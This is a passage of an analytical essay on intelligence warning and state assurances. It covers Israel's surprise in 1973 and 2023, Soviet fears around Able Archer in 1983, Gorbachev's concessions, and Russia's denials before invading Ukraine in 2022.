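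| 1 October | Egypt begins a large exercise beside the canal | Egypt had held similar exercises before |
| Early October | Egypt announces that officers may take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca, and releases some reservists | The exercise is nearly over |
| 4–5 October | Soviet families fly out of Egypt and Syria | Moscow has quarrelled with both, or fears an Israeli attack |
| Night of 5–6 October | Marwan tells the head of the Mossad, in London, that war will start the next day | None |

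Meir asked Hussein whether Syria would fight alone, and he said he thought it would act together with Egypt. This agreed with the second part of the Concept, which held that Syria would not attack without Egypt. From that rule, an analyst could conclude either that the Syrian deployment was harmless because Egypt was not going to attack, or that Egypt was preparing to attack because Syria was. Israeli intelligence drew the first conclusion because it was surer about Egypt, although its evidence about Syria was newer.

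An exercise is good cover because it explains most of the attack preparations an enemy can see, such as moving troops, bridges and ammunition to the front. In the worked example above, a large exercise made forward stocks much weaker evidence of an attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, drawing on declassified Agranat protocols, reports that at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know on 4 October that an attack was coming. Almost any Egyptian officer spying for Israel would therefore have sincerely reported that this was an exercise.

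The explanation that Egypt was holding an exercise still had weaknesses. The Agranat Commission called the deployment unprecedented in the size of the forces and in how they faced the front. On 1 and 3 October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command's intelligence staff, gave papers on Egypt's preparations for war to his superior, who did not send them on, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts. An Egyptian exercise also couldn't explain Syria's deployment, which the analysts treated separately as a defensive measure. Each explanation was plausible alone, but if both were true, two allies had massed their armies in the same week by coincidence, whereas a joint attack would explain both deployments.

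The departure of the Soviet families was stronger evidence. An exercise would not explain flying children out of two countries, and Egypt and Syria had no wish to reveal their plans in this way. A quarrel with Moscow could conceivably have explained the departures from Egypt, where Sadat had expelled Soviet military advisers in July 1972, but it was a poor explanation for those from Syria. On Friday 5 October the intelligence branch began to doubt its judgement. According to the Agranat Commission, the branch still rated war a "low probability", and even "lower than low", in its summary.

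At about 4.30 the next morning, Zeira reported that Egypt and Syria would attack at 18.00. Meir ordered full mobilisation but refused to let the air force strike first, because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 14.00, having agreed on an early afternoon start only three days before.

### The cost of false alarms

Reservists made up most of Israel's wartime army, so a full mobilisation took workers away from farms and factories. Israel could not afford to mobilise every time Egypt held exercises. Egypt kept a large standing army near the canal and could repeat its exercises more cheaply. Its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, later wrote that Egypt had called up and released reservists more than twenty times in 1973.

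Each time no attack follows a warning, the government also has a reason to doubt the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks its source is equally likely to be good or poor. When a good source gives a warning, there is a 50% chance that the enemy has planned an attack. With a poor source, the chance is 5%. The government mobilises after each warning, and no attack follows. The middle column assumes that planned attacks always go ahead, while the last column assumes that the enemy calls off half of them when it sees the mobilisation.

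| Warnings that have ended quietly | Chance that the next warning is right, if planned attacks always go ahead | The same, if mobilisation stops half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 21% | 25% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 11% | 19% |

If mobilising in time would prevent a loss six times its cost, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds one in six, or about 17%. Under the middle column's assumption, the government should ignore the third warning. Under the last column's assumption, it should still act on the fourth, because mobilising may be why the earlier alarms passed without an attack. The government can't easily tell which assumption is right, since an attack that the enemy called off looks the same as one it never planned. The Israelis who gave Zeira credit for predicting the quiet spring were in effect using the middle column.

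### What the Agranat Commission found

The cabinet voted for an inquiry in November 1973, after public pressure. Meir had promised a systematic investigation in which "heads would not roll", according to the Israel State Archives. The commission, led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, published a partial report in April 1974 that recommended removing several senior officers.

The commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. First, the analysts clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Second, Zeira had assured the army that he could always warn it of an all-out war in time to call up the reserves, but the commission found no grounds for this promise. Third, his staff received numerous warnings in the last days before the war and explained them away as an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian defensive deployment.

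Zeira's promise probably did as much harm as the Concept. Israel's defence plans depended on it, so the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone. Israeli commanders had trusted an assurance from their own side more than it deserved. It let them wait for certainty, when a 10% chance of war might otherwise have justified calling up some reservists.

The commission also thought Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the last week and a large one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This was reasonable because, with an army at full strength across the canal, wrongly predicting no attack was very dangerous. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research, Arye Shalev, from their posts. It found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had not been obliged to order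 more than his officers advised, and it praised Meir's decision to mobilise on the last morning.

### One man or a shared assumption?

There is a good case against Zeira personally. The commission described him as brilliant and self-confident, and too ready to act as the final judge on intelligence. According to the Jerusalem Post, the commission told him in a letter that he had failed to disclose fully what he knew about the Soviet evacuation. The commission also criticised him for not using additional means of collecting information. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph identifies these as listening devices in Egypt, which Elazar believed were already switched on. If so, Elazar took the lack of warnings from these devices as evidence of peace when they were switched off.

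But Zeira had held his post for only a year, and he inherited the Concept from a research staff that Shalev had led since 1967. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an intelligence officer received a reprimand after warning just before the war that Syria would attack. Penney recounts in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that American analysts also judged that there would be no attack. They relied partly on Israeli assessments, so their agreement was not fully independent.

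Shalom shows that politicians shared a broader version of the assumption. In a speech to senior security officials on 17 July 1973, Dayan discussed the recent summit between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and thought both powers wanted to avoid war. Air power was not his main subject. Meir had told Hussein in May that Moscow would push its allies towards a settlement. A participant in an army staff meeting on 16 April, probably the intelligence chief, had seen the flaw in this reasoning. He said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even if the Russians told them not to.

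Some writers doubt that the Concept was the problem. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that analysts always need working assumptions and that the commission mistook normal practice for dogma. It adds that one member, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, had asked Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before he agreed to serve. His inquiry is a reason to be wary of the commission's leniency towards ministers. The defence of working assumptions is less convincing, because analysts can say in advance what would make them abandon one. Zeira's staff kept theirs despite an unprecedented deployment on two fronts.

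Northern Command, which faced Syria, did better with much the same information. JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released* says the command warned headquarters of trouble and strengthened its forces, so the Syrian attack surprised it less. This suggests that the shared assumption made Israel slow to worry over the summer but did not make surprise inevitable. Zeira bears more of the blame for the last week, since he withheld facts from people who might have overruled him. Of the two older theories of surprise, Whaley's account of deception fits the staged exercise, and Wohlstetter's account of noise fits the years of empty threats before it.

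### October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, surprised Israel again. Benson (2026) reports in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack* that roughly 5,000 fighters from Hamas and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, took part. About 1,200 people died, and the attackers abducted 252.

Hamas had seemed to want calm. It stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023, and it sought more permits for Gazans to work in Israel. Staying out seemed more credible than a verbal assurance because Hamas gave up a chance to fight. But an organisation saving its strength for a larger attack would also willingly forgo a smaller fight, like the hostile state in Kydd's model when the first-round stakes are low.

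Israel had the plan of attack, which the army called "Jericho Wall". Intelligence officers first found a version in 2018 and obtained a more detailed one in May 2022, according to ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*. The plan described overrunning the army division that guarded the Gaza border and attacking Israeli territory beyond it. Southern Command's worst case assumed several dozen attackers entering at six to eight points. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time of the attack, has said he did not know of the plan until late October 2023.

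Most senior officers who discussed the document thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build. That was understandable, because armies write many plans that they never carry out. But Hamas had rehearsed capturing bases and communities, and in the last year it had improved its ability to hit observation posts and breach the border barrier. These preparations were better evidence than the plan because they brought Hamas closer to being able to attack. Some of the officers who read the 2022 version didn't know that its core dated from 2018. If they had known, they could have seen that Hamas had kept working on the same idea for years.

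Two or three junior intelligence officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, a woman known as V., belonged to the signals intelligence unit. The army had kept a permanent devil's advocate unit since the 1973 war to challenge its assumptions, and in September 2023 it set up "red teams" for much the same purpose. The red teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that the Hamas leader, Yahya Sinwar, was pragmatic and did not want escalation. Their agreement added little, because reviewers who start from the same reports and habits of thought as everyone else may well reach the same conclusion.

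Some of Hamas's preparations, like the Egyptian exercise, could also pass for ordinary activity. Protests along the border fence, which Israel had learned to treat as routine, gave cover for planting explosives. The night before the attack, Israeli officers noticed unusual activity in Gaza, including phones switching to Israeli SIM cards, and thought it might be a drill.

The army and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, published summaries of their own inquiries in early 2025. The army found that it had thought Hamas did not want a full-scale war and had expected early warning if this changed. Shin Bet acknowledged that it had received the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated it as a serious threat. A later inquiry into the fall of one border outpost found that troops there had trained mainly for disturbances at the fence, according to ynet's *IDF probe*.

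In 2026 Roni Numa, a retired general leading a review of how the army handled the plan, gave some early conclusions. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that he criticized excessive reliance on technology and was surprised that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. The panel's emerging view, according to the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, is that the army misinterpreted its information rather than lacking it, and that the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas lasted through three chiefs of staff. That makes it hard to blame one intelligence chief, as many Israelis did in 1974. The news site Srugim reports that in October 2026 a former army investigator complained on the radio that the panel had still not published its findings.

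The army's inquiries did not examine political leaders, although ministers had approved the policy of keeping Gaza quiet. In June 2026, the High Court stopped the state comptroller from completing four reports on the failures, according to Arutz Sheva's *חקירת מחדלי ה-7 באוקטובר*. On 25 November, parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for an independent state commission. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister at the time of the attack, has long opposed such a commission, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The bill must pass three more votes.

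The army closed its own investigations on 4 October 2026, and its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation. According to Fabian, in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military*, the army now intends to prepare for surprise based on what an enemy can do rather than what it seems to intend. Such a policy would have put more troops on the Gaza border in 2023 and on the canal in 1973. But Israel's neighbours can always do more than they intend, so the policy requires either a larger standing army, which Zamir wants, or more frequent call-ups of reservists. The army's new doctrine also includes "proactive offensive action" against growing threats, so Israel must still decide when to strike first, and a neighbour arming out of fear may look like a growing threat.

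## Washington and Moscow, 1981 to 1989: a feared attack and true assurances

The earlier cases all ended in an attack or a war, so they are a biased sample. A sign that appeared in all of them may be just as common when nobody attacks. The last decade of the Cold War provides a comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union both armed heavily and promised peace, and neither attacked the other.

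The Soviet Union had been deploying new SS-20 missiles aimed at western Europe since the late 1970s, and NATO planned to respond by deploying American cruise and Pershing II missiles there from late 1983. President Ronald Reagan was also buying more accurate long-range missiles, and in March 1983 he announced research into a defence against Soviet ones. Soviet leaders had to judge whether the United States was preparing for a first strike. A few years later, American leaders had to judge whether Mikhail Gorbachev's promises of peace were sincere.

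### What the KGB counted

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main task was to detect Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Unredacted (2014), a blog on declassified documents, reports that the KGB received funding for 300 new positions to run it. The Soviet commanders of the 1980s had lived through Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 and did not intend to be caught off guard as Stalin had been.

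In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations a list of tasks, such as finding out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) contains a fuller list. Officers were to look for crowded parking at the White House, staff working on Sundays, officials leaving dinners early, former presidents arriving in Washington, museum closures, transfers of money to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. The list also included more telling signs, such as crews loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that didn't normally carry them.

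The KGB wanted signs of an attack "at a very early stage", before anyone gave the order, according to instructions quoted by the Nuclear Museum. But the earlier a sign appears, the more innocent explanations it usually has. For example, a car park might be full because officials were planning a war or because they were arguing about the budget.

The length of the list also made false alarms likely. The KGB eventually settled on 292 indicators. Suppose each had a 5% chance of appearing in any fortnight for some harmless reason. About 15 would then appear every fortnight in peacetime. If officers reported those 15 and left out the 277 that didn't appear, headquarters would get a steady supply of alarming facts and couldn't tell whether 15 was more than usual.

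The reporting rules encouraged this. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that stations had to pass on alarming information even if their officers didn't believe it. Officers at his own station ignored the programme until they realised that Moscow was serious about it. They then sent reports in the summer of 1983 that he later thought might have added to the alarm.

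The Soviet Union's own behaviour was also likely to trigger some indicators. The 1984 catalogue included expulsions of Soviet officials, demonstrations near Soviet offices and a rise in anti-Soviet propaganda. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Protests and anti-Soviet speeches were likely after that, whether or not Washington was planning a war.

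### Able Archer

Every autumn, NATO headquarters staff practised requesting and ordering the use of nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer. In 1983 they used new message formats and pretended to move from normal readiness through each stage of alert, according to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), an American research group that obtains and publishes secret documents. The exercise followed weeks of larger manoeuvres, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

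The KGB had warned in its February directive that an attack might come disguised as manoeuvres. That warning could lead its readers to mistake an exercise for an attack, the reverse of the mistake Israeli analysts made in 1973.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for the US Air Forces in Europe, saw part of the Soviet reaction. His later memorandum appears in the *Editorial Note* that the State Department published in its official history and later deleted. On 5 November he read that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on alert and had been ordered to arm one squadron in each regiment, ready to take off at 30 minutes' notice. If the order covered every regiment, that meant at least 108 aircraft. When his commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, Perroots advised him to wait.

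Perroots learned weeks later that the alert had extended to Soviet air units in Poland and had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. An American alert would have been a reasonable precaution, but it would also have given Soviet officers one of the better signs of an impending attack on their list of indicators.

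When Perroots retired in January 1989, he complained that nobody had studied the episode properly. His complaint led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to produce *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), for which its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 British and American officials. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) report the board's main conclusions in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger". Its evidence included more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them.

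The board criticised the American intelligence estimates of May and August 1984 most strongly. The analysts firmly believed that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and dismissed their talk of it as propaganda. Yet in the May estimate the analysts admitted that they were unsure how the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, made decisions, and that they had not examined in detail how the Soviets might have assessed NATO's exercises. The board wanted them to set out rival explanations and compare the risks of being wrong about each. It also criticised the assumption that, because Americans knew they would not start a war, the Kremlin must know it too. Jervis had found the same assumption in the NATO hearings of 1949.

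### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

Several historians think the board mistook a local alert for a crisis. Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny have questioned the claim that war was close, and Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue against it in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*. He finds that in 1983 RYAN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The evidence linking RYAN to Able Archer comes almost entirely from Gordievsky, who, according to Perroots, knew nothing of the military alert.

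Moscow also had better evidence than parked cars. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the network that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order, so silence on that network was reassuring.

Miles also points out that the Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner disaster, but discussed only domestic business in its first meeting after Able Archer. He adds that Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons, which would be odd if their commanders feared an attack. Jones and colleagues date the end of the suspension of normal flying to 10 November, so the alert may not have ended just as the exercise reached that stage.

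The two camps often rely on the same witnesses. In July 1981 Andropov said that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". The National Security Archive (2018) sees this as a sign that he thought an attack possible, while Miles sees it as a sign that he didn't expect one. The words fit Miles's reading better, though Andropov added that he might be wrong. General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces recalled that his units went on combat alert, but that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise.

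Public statements are less useful. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, said in November 1983 that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. Moscow was then campaigning against the new American missiles, so he would have had reason to say this even if he felt safe. A confidential article in the General Staff's journal made the same point in February 1984, and it deserves more weight because its author was not writing for Western voters. Later denials by Soviet generals are weaker evidence, since few officers want to admit they panicked.

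The Politburo's agenda is probably the best evidence, because nobody drew it up to impress foreigners. It suggests that Soviet air commanders took real precautions in November 1983, but that the leadership did not expect an attack that week. An accident could still have happened if the Americans had answered the Soviet alert with one of their own.

Reagan wavered over whether the fear was real. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the president thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid to sway him, and that he should ignore them either way. But on 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that they were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one. That assurance would have been true, but a president who was planning an attack could have said the same thing.

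### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. He gave up nothing by making that proposal, but his other steps required more sacrifice, and each is worth comparing with what a hostile leadership would have done.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, although the United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. A hostile leadership could have paused testing too, because it already had thousands of warheads, could start again whenever it liked, and could hope that public opinion would force Washington to stop work on new weapons.

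The missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 went further, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To comply, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had also dropped his demands that the treaty restrict Reagan's missile defence research and count British and French weapons.

Even so, a hostile Soviet leadership might have signed the treaty. It could still have hit every target in western Europe with longer-range missiles, and the treaty eliminated the Pershing II, which Andropov had said could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Some American critics feared that the treaty would weaken the tie between the United States and its allies, a result an aggressor would have welcomed.

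The inspections were harder to explain as a trick. Soviet governments had resisted them for decades as a licence to spy. Now American inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed, visit bases at short notice and live for years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk. During the negotiations Soviet officials accepted such wide inspections that the Americans narrowed their own proposals, partly to protect secrets at American sites. A government that is cheating has more to lose from inspection than an honest one. But the inspectors could check only what the treaty covered, and Moscow was meanwhile hiding a large biological weapons programme outside it.

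Gorbachev began withdrawing troops from Afghanistan in May 1988, and the last of them left in February 1989. The Soviet Union had about 100,000 soldiers there and had lost around 14,000. Leaving damaged its prestige and endangered an allied government, though Moscow continued to arm that government. Even an expansionist state might abandon a war it could not win, so the withdrawal was only modest evidence about Soviet plans for Europe.

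On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. In all it would remove 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from those countries, along with assault troops and river-crossing units.

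A leadership planning to attack western Europe would have had strong reason not to withdraw these forces, because it would need them for a sudden advance and bringing them back would give NATO warning. The withdrawal also made it harder to keep unpopular communist governments in power. The cuts came close to meeting Kydd's condition that a concession be one that a hostile state would be unwilling to make but a peaceful state could make safely. They were safe because nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion of the Soviet Union. But the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have more tanks in Europe than NATO, and on the day of the speech the cuts had only been promised.

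The strongest evidence that Moscow's assurances were true came in 1989. Poland chose a non-communist prime minister in August and the Berlin Wall opened in November, but the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks. A government that wanted only a pause before resuming its rivalry with Washington would have tried much harder to keep its allies.

### Who changed their minds, and when

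| Reader | When they came to see a real change | Evidence that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| George Shultz, secretary of state | During 1987 | Negotiations, acceptance of inspections, and a private promise to leave Afghanistan |
| Reagan | Gradually from 1985, and openly by May 1988 | Meetings with Gorbachev, and the missile treaty |
| Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary | Not before he resigned in November 1987 | Continuing Soviet weapons production |
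| CIA | Still divided in April 1989 | Soviet forces and military spending |
| President George H. W. Bush | During 1989 | Restraint in Eastern Europe |

The officials who dealt with Soviet leaders in person were generally the first to change their view of Soviet intentions, a pattern Keren Yarhi-Milo has studied. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Shultz privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Shultz took this seriously months before Gorbachev announced a date. In December 1987 Reagan remarked that Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader who had not reaffirmed the goal of a communist world. In Moscow the following May, Reagan told reporters that he had been speaking of another time when he called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

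Reagan's success is not a good argument for trusting personal impressions, because Chamberlain also trusted his impression of Hitler, who followed his promises with new demands. Reagan had better evidence to check his impressions against, because after Gorbachev made his promises, American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy missiles.

Officials who counted Soviet weapons were slower to change their views. American estimates of Soviet military spending kept rising until 1988, so Weinberger could fairly say that Soviet speeches had changed faster than arms production. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, advised Reagan before the 1987 summit that Gorbachev wanted time to modernise the economy and had not given up the long-term contest. The hypothesis was reasonable at the time, but it made analysts slow to imagine large concessions. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's Soviet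 analysis, told senators on the day of Gorbachev's United Nations speech that if his office had predicted the cut announced in it, people would have called for his head.

In April 1989, analysts still disagreed about whether Gorbachev was buying time or had rethought Soviet interests, according to an estimate on the "Gorbachev challenge" in *At Cold War's End*, the CIA's collection of declassified estimates. In another estimate that year, quoted by the National Security Archive, analysts would not rule out a pre-emptive Soviet attack on NATO during a crisis. Governments can also strike first out of fear, and Able Archer had given the West some reason to worry that Moscow might.

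When Bush took office in January 1989, he ordered a review of policy toward Moscow instead of continuing Reagan's. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected Gorbachev of a peace offensive meant to divide the Western alliance. By May Bush was publicly asking for more deeds, including self-determination in Eastern Europe, and by the end of the year he had seen them. The pause did the United States little harm, but Gorbachev's defenders argue that it hurt him more, because Western governments were slow to help when his reforms began to fail.

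### Retreat from weakness

Economic weakness could also explain Gorbachev's concessions. The Soviet economy was growing slowly, the price of oil had collapsed in 1986, and the armed forces took a far larger share of national output than they did in the United States. A hostile government in that position might also have made concessions, hoping to resume the rivalry once it had recovered. Scholars including William Wohlforth and Randall Schweller attribute the end of the Cold War largely to the Soviet Union's loss of relative power.

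Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peaceful leadership would make a large troop cut 50% of the time, and a hostile but prosperous one 5% of the time. The cut is then ten times as likely from the peaceful leadership. If a hostile leadership short of money would make the cut 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.25, and an observer learns almost nothing about intentions from the cut.

But weakness explains some of the concessions much better than others. Discharging 500,000 soldiers and leaving Afghanistan saved money, but scrapping existing missiles saved comparatively little, and admitting American inspectors saved nothing. Gorbachev also did not need to withdraw river-crossing units in particular to save money. A government that wanted to economise but keep the option of attack could have made its cuts in Siberia.

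The Soviet Union was also weak under Andropov. Jones and colleagues describe a KGB computer model that used some 40,000 factors and estimated that Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power by 1984. Andropov's government responded to the decline with more vigilance and more weapons, while a few years later Gorbachev responded with concessions. Weakness alone therefore can't explain Gorbachev's choice, although his problems were worse and better understood. Trachtenberg notes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Soviet leaders took a while to realise how deep the trouble was.

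Economic weakness probably explains why Moscow had to change course, and Gorbachev's own aims explain much of the direction he took. By the end of 1989 an observer could reasonably have concluded that he did not intend to attack, but it was much harder to say what a later Soviet government would want, particularly a richer one. Dick Cheney, Bush's defence secretary, predicted in April 1989 that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile to the West might replace him. In August 1991 senior officials put Gorbachev under house arrest and tried to take power. Their leaders included Kryuchkov, who had run the KGB's foreign intelligence during RYAN. The coup collapsed within three days.

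## Russia's denials before the 2022 invasion, and its assurances to Europe since

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its soil. It agreed to give them up, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would not use force against its territory or independence. Russia broke that assurance in 2014 by annexing Crimea and backing armed separatists in the Donbas region. In 2021 it massed troops near Ukraine twice. President Vladimir Putin's government denied any plan to invade, then invaded on 24 February 2022. European governments are now weighing Russia's similar denial that it plans to attack them.

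### Two build-ups in one year

In March and April 2021 Russia moved more than 100,000 troops towards Ukraine, by the European Union's count, and said it was testing their readiness. President Joe Biden called Putin on 13 April and proposed a summit. Nine days later the Russian defence minister announced that the troops would go home. Many did, but they left equipment behind.

Putin may have been bluffing to get the summit, rehearsing, or preparing an option he had not yet decided to use. According to the BBC's *Ukraine* (2022), which draws on interviews with Western intelligence officials, analysts could see the spring deployment in satellite images but had little idea what Moscow intended. From the summer, American and British agencies saw a small group of senior Russians planning to invade the whole country. If so, Putin may well have settled on war only after the spring troops had started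 to leave. The second build-up began in October and for some weeks looked much like the first.

| Date | What Moscow said or announced | The build-up at that point |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Troop movements inside Russia threaten nobody | Over 90,000 troops near Ukraine, by Kyiv's count |
| 17 December | Draft treaties with the United States and NATO | Over 100,000 |
| 10 January 2022 | A deputy foreign minister says in Geneva that Russia has no plan to attack | About 100,000, with units from the Far East soon on their way to Belarus |
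| 4 February | Joint statement with China | Troops and aircraft arriving in Belarus |
| 10 February | An exercise begins in Belarus, after which the troops are to go home | About 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus, by NATO's estimate |
| 15 February | Some units are returning to base | Still growing, according to NATO and Washington |
| 20 February | The ambassador in Washington denies any plan to invade, and Belarus extends the exercise | 169,000 to 190,000, by an American estimate that included separatist forces |
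| 23 February | Putin says he is open to dialogue, but not about Russia's security interests | Many units in attack positions |

The draft treaties would have barred Ukraine from NATO and required the alliance to pull its forces out of countries that had joined since 1997. Stalin had expected an ultimatum like this before any German attack in 1941, but none came, whereas Russia issued its demands and still invaded. A government may make large demands to bargain hard or to get a refusal it can cite later. Moscow published the drafts almost at once, which made it harder for Putin to settle for less, so the drafts were probably slight evidence that Russia would go to war.

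In the statement of 4 February, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, described a friendship without limits and opposed any further enlargement of NATO. China did not promise to fight, so this was an entente rather than an alliance. It was useful to Putin, who was moving troops from the Chinese border to Belarus and would need customers if the West imposed sanctions. But he would also have wanted Chinese support if he had planned only a long campaign of pressure.

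Russia's announced withdrawal was much more revealing, because outsiders could check it. The defence ministry showed tanks leaving on trains, yet Western counts of the troops near Ukraine kept rising. A government using its army to extract concessions wants the other side to keep feeling threatened, so pretending to withdraw would give up some of that pressure for nothing. A government about to attack, however, may gain surprise by pretending. Some units may really have been rotating home, but that would not explain the growing total.

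Some of the denials may have been sincere. The BBC was told that certain Russian officials first learned of the plan from William Burns, the CIA director, when he went to Moscow in November 2021 to say that Washington knew about it. A diplomat kept in ignorance, as Lichnowsky was in 1914, can give an honest assurance that is worthless. Massicot (2023) describes how Burns and the American ambassador confronted Nikolai Patrushev, a hawkish adviser close to Putin. Patrushev said nothing about the invasion but looked them in the eye, which Burns took to mean that Russia believed its army could get what it wanted. Patrushev would have lost nothing by denying the plan, so his silence was better evidence than his colleagues' denials.

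### Why governments disagreed

The Intercept (2022) reported in March that Russia's deployment had been easy to watch and that Russia had done little to hide it, but that Putin's intentions had been hard to establish. The United States expected an invasion, but only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings of a full-scale war, according to LRT's summary of a Washington Post investigation, *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022).

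Much of the difference came from access to secret plans. Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022) reports that American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and army at several points. Britain worked on the material with the Americans. Other allies heard the conclusions but usually not their sources, so officials in Paris and Berlin had to decide how far to trust Washington as well as Moscow.

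The allies had reasons to doubt the intelligence about Russia's plans. In 2003 the United States and Britain had justified invading Iraq with emphatic and mistaken claims about its weapons. According to the Post's account, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022), some allies also remembered that only months earlier Washington had badly overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive without American troops. That mistake gave them good reason to distrust American forecasts of how a war would go, but less reason to distrust intelligence about what Russian officers were planning.

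Many sceptics also thought an invasion would be irrational. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that French intelligence services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and believed Moscow had other options. They were right about the cost but wrong about the invasion, because Putin did not share their estimate. Western officials told the BBC that the Russian leadership really believed Ukrainians would welcome its troops with flags. To predict what Putin would do, the French needed to know what he thought the war would cost.

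The size of the Russian force led to the same mistake. By a common rule of thumb, holding hostile territory takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or around 820,000 for Ukraine's 41 million people. Russia had at most 190,000 in place, fewer than five per 1,000. Defence analysts in Kyiv argued in January that this could not be an army of occupation. The force did turn out to be too small, but a government that expected no resistance would not have thought it needed 820,000 soldiers.

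It is harder to tell what Ukraine's leaders believed. In late January 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky asked foreign leaders to stop spreading panic. He later said that open warnings would have wrecked the economy before any fighting began, so his public doubts are poor evidence of what he privately believed. His military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, had predicted in November 2021 that Russia would attack around the end of January. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in January that he thought Moscow had not yet decided whether to attack. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

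Comparing the countries gives a rough idea of which causes mattered most. Britain had made the same error over Iraq and still believed the warning, though many officials in London resisted it until late in the year, when the Joint Intelligence Committee formally judged an invasion "highly likely". The Baltic states were outside the Anglo-American operation but had long expected the worst of Moscow. France and Germany had neither the full evidence nor the Baltic states' suspicion of Moscow. Either the evidence or the suspicion seems to have been enough to overcome the other doubts, though the comparison covers too few countries to prove it.

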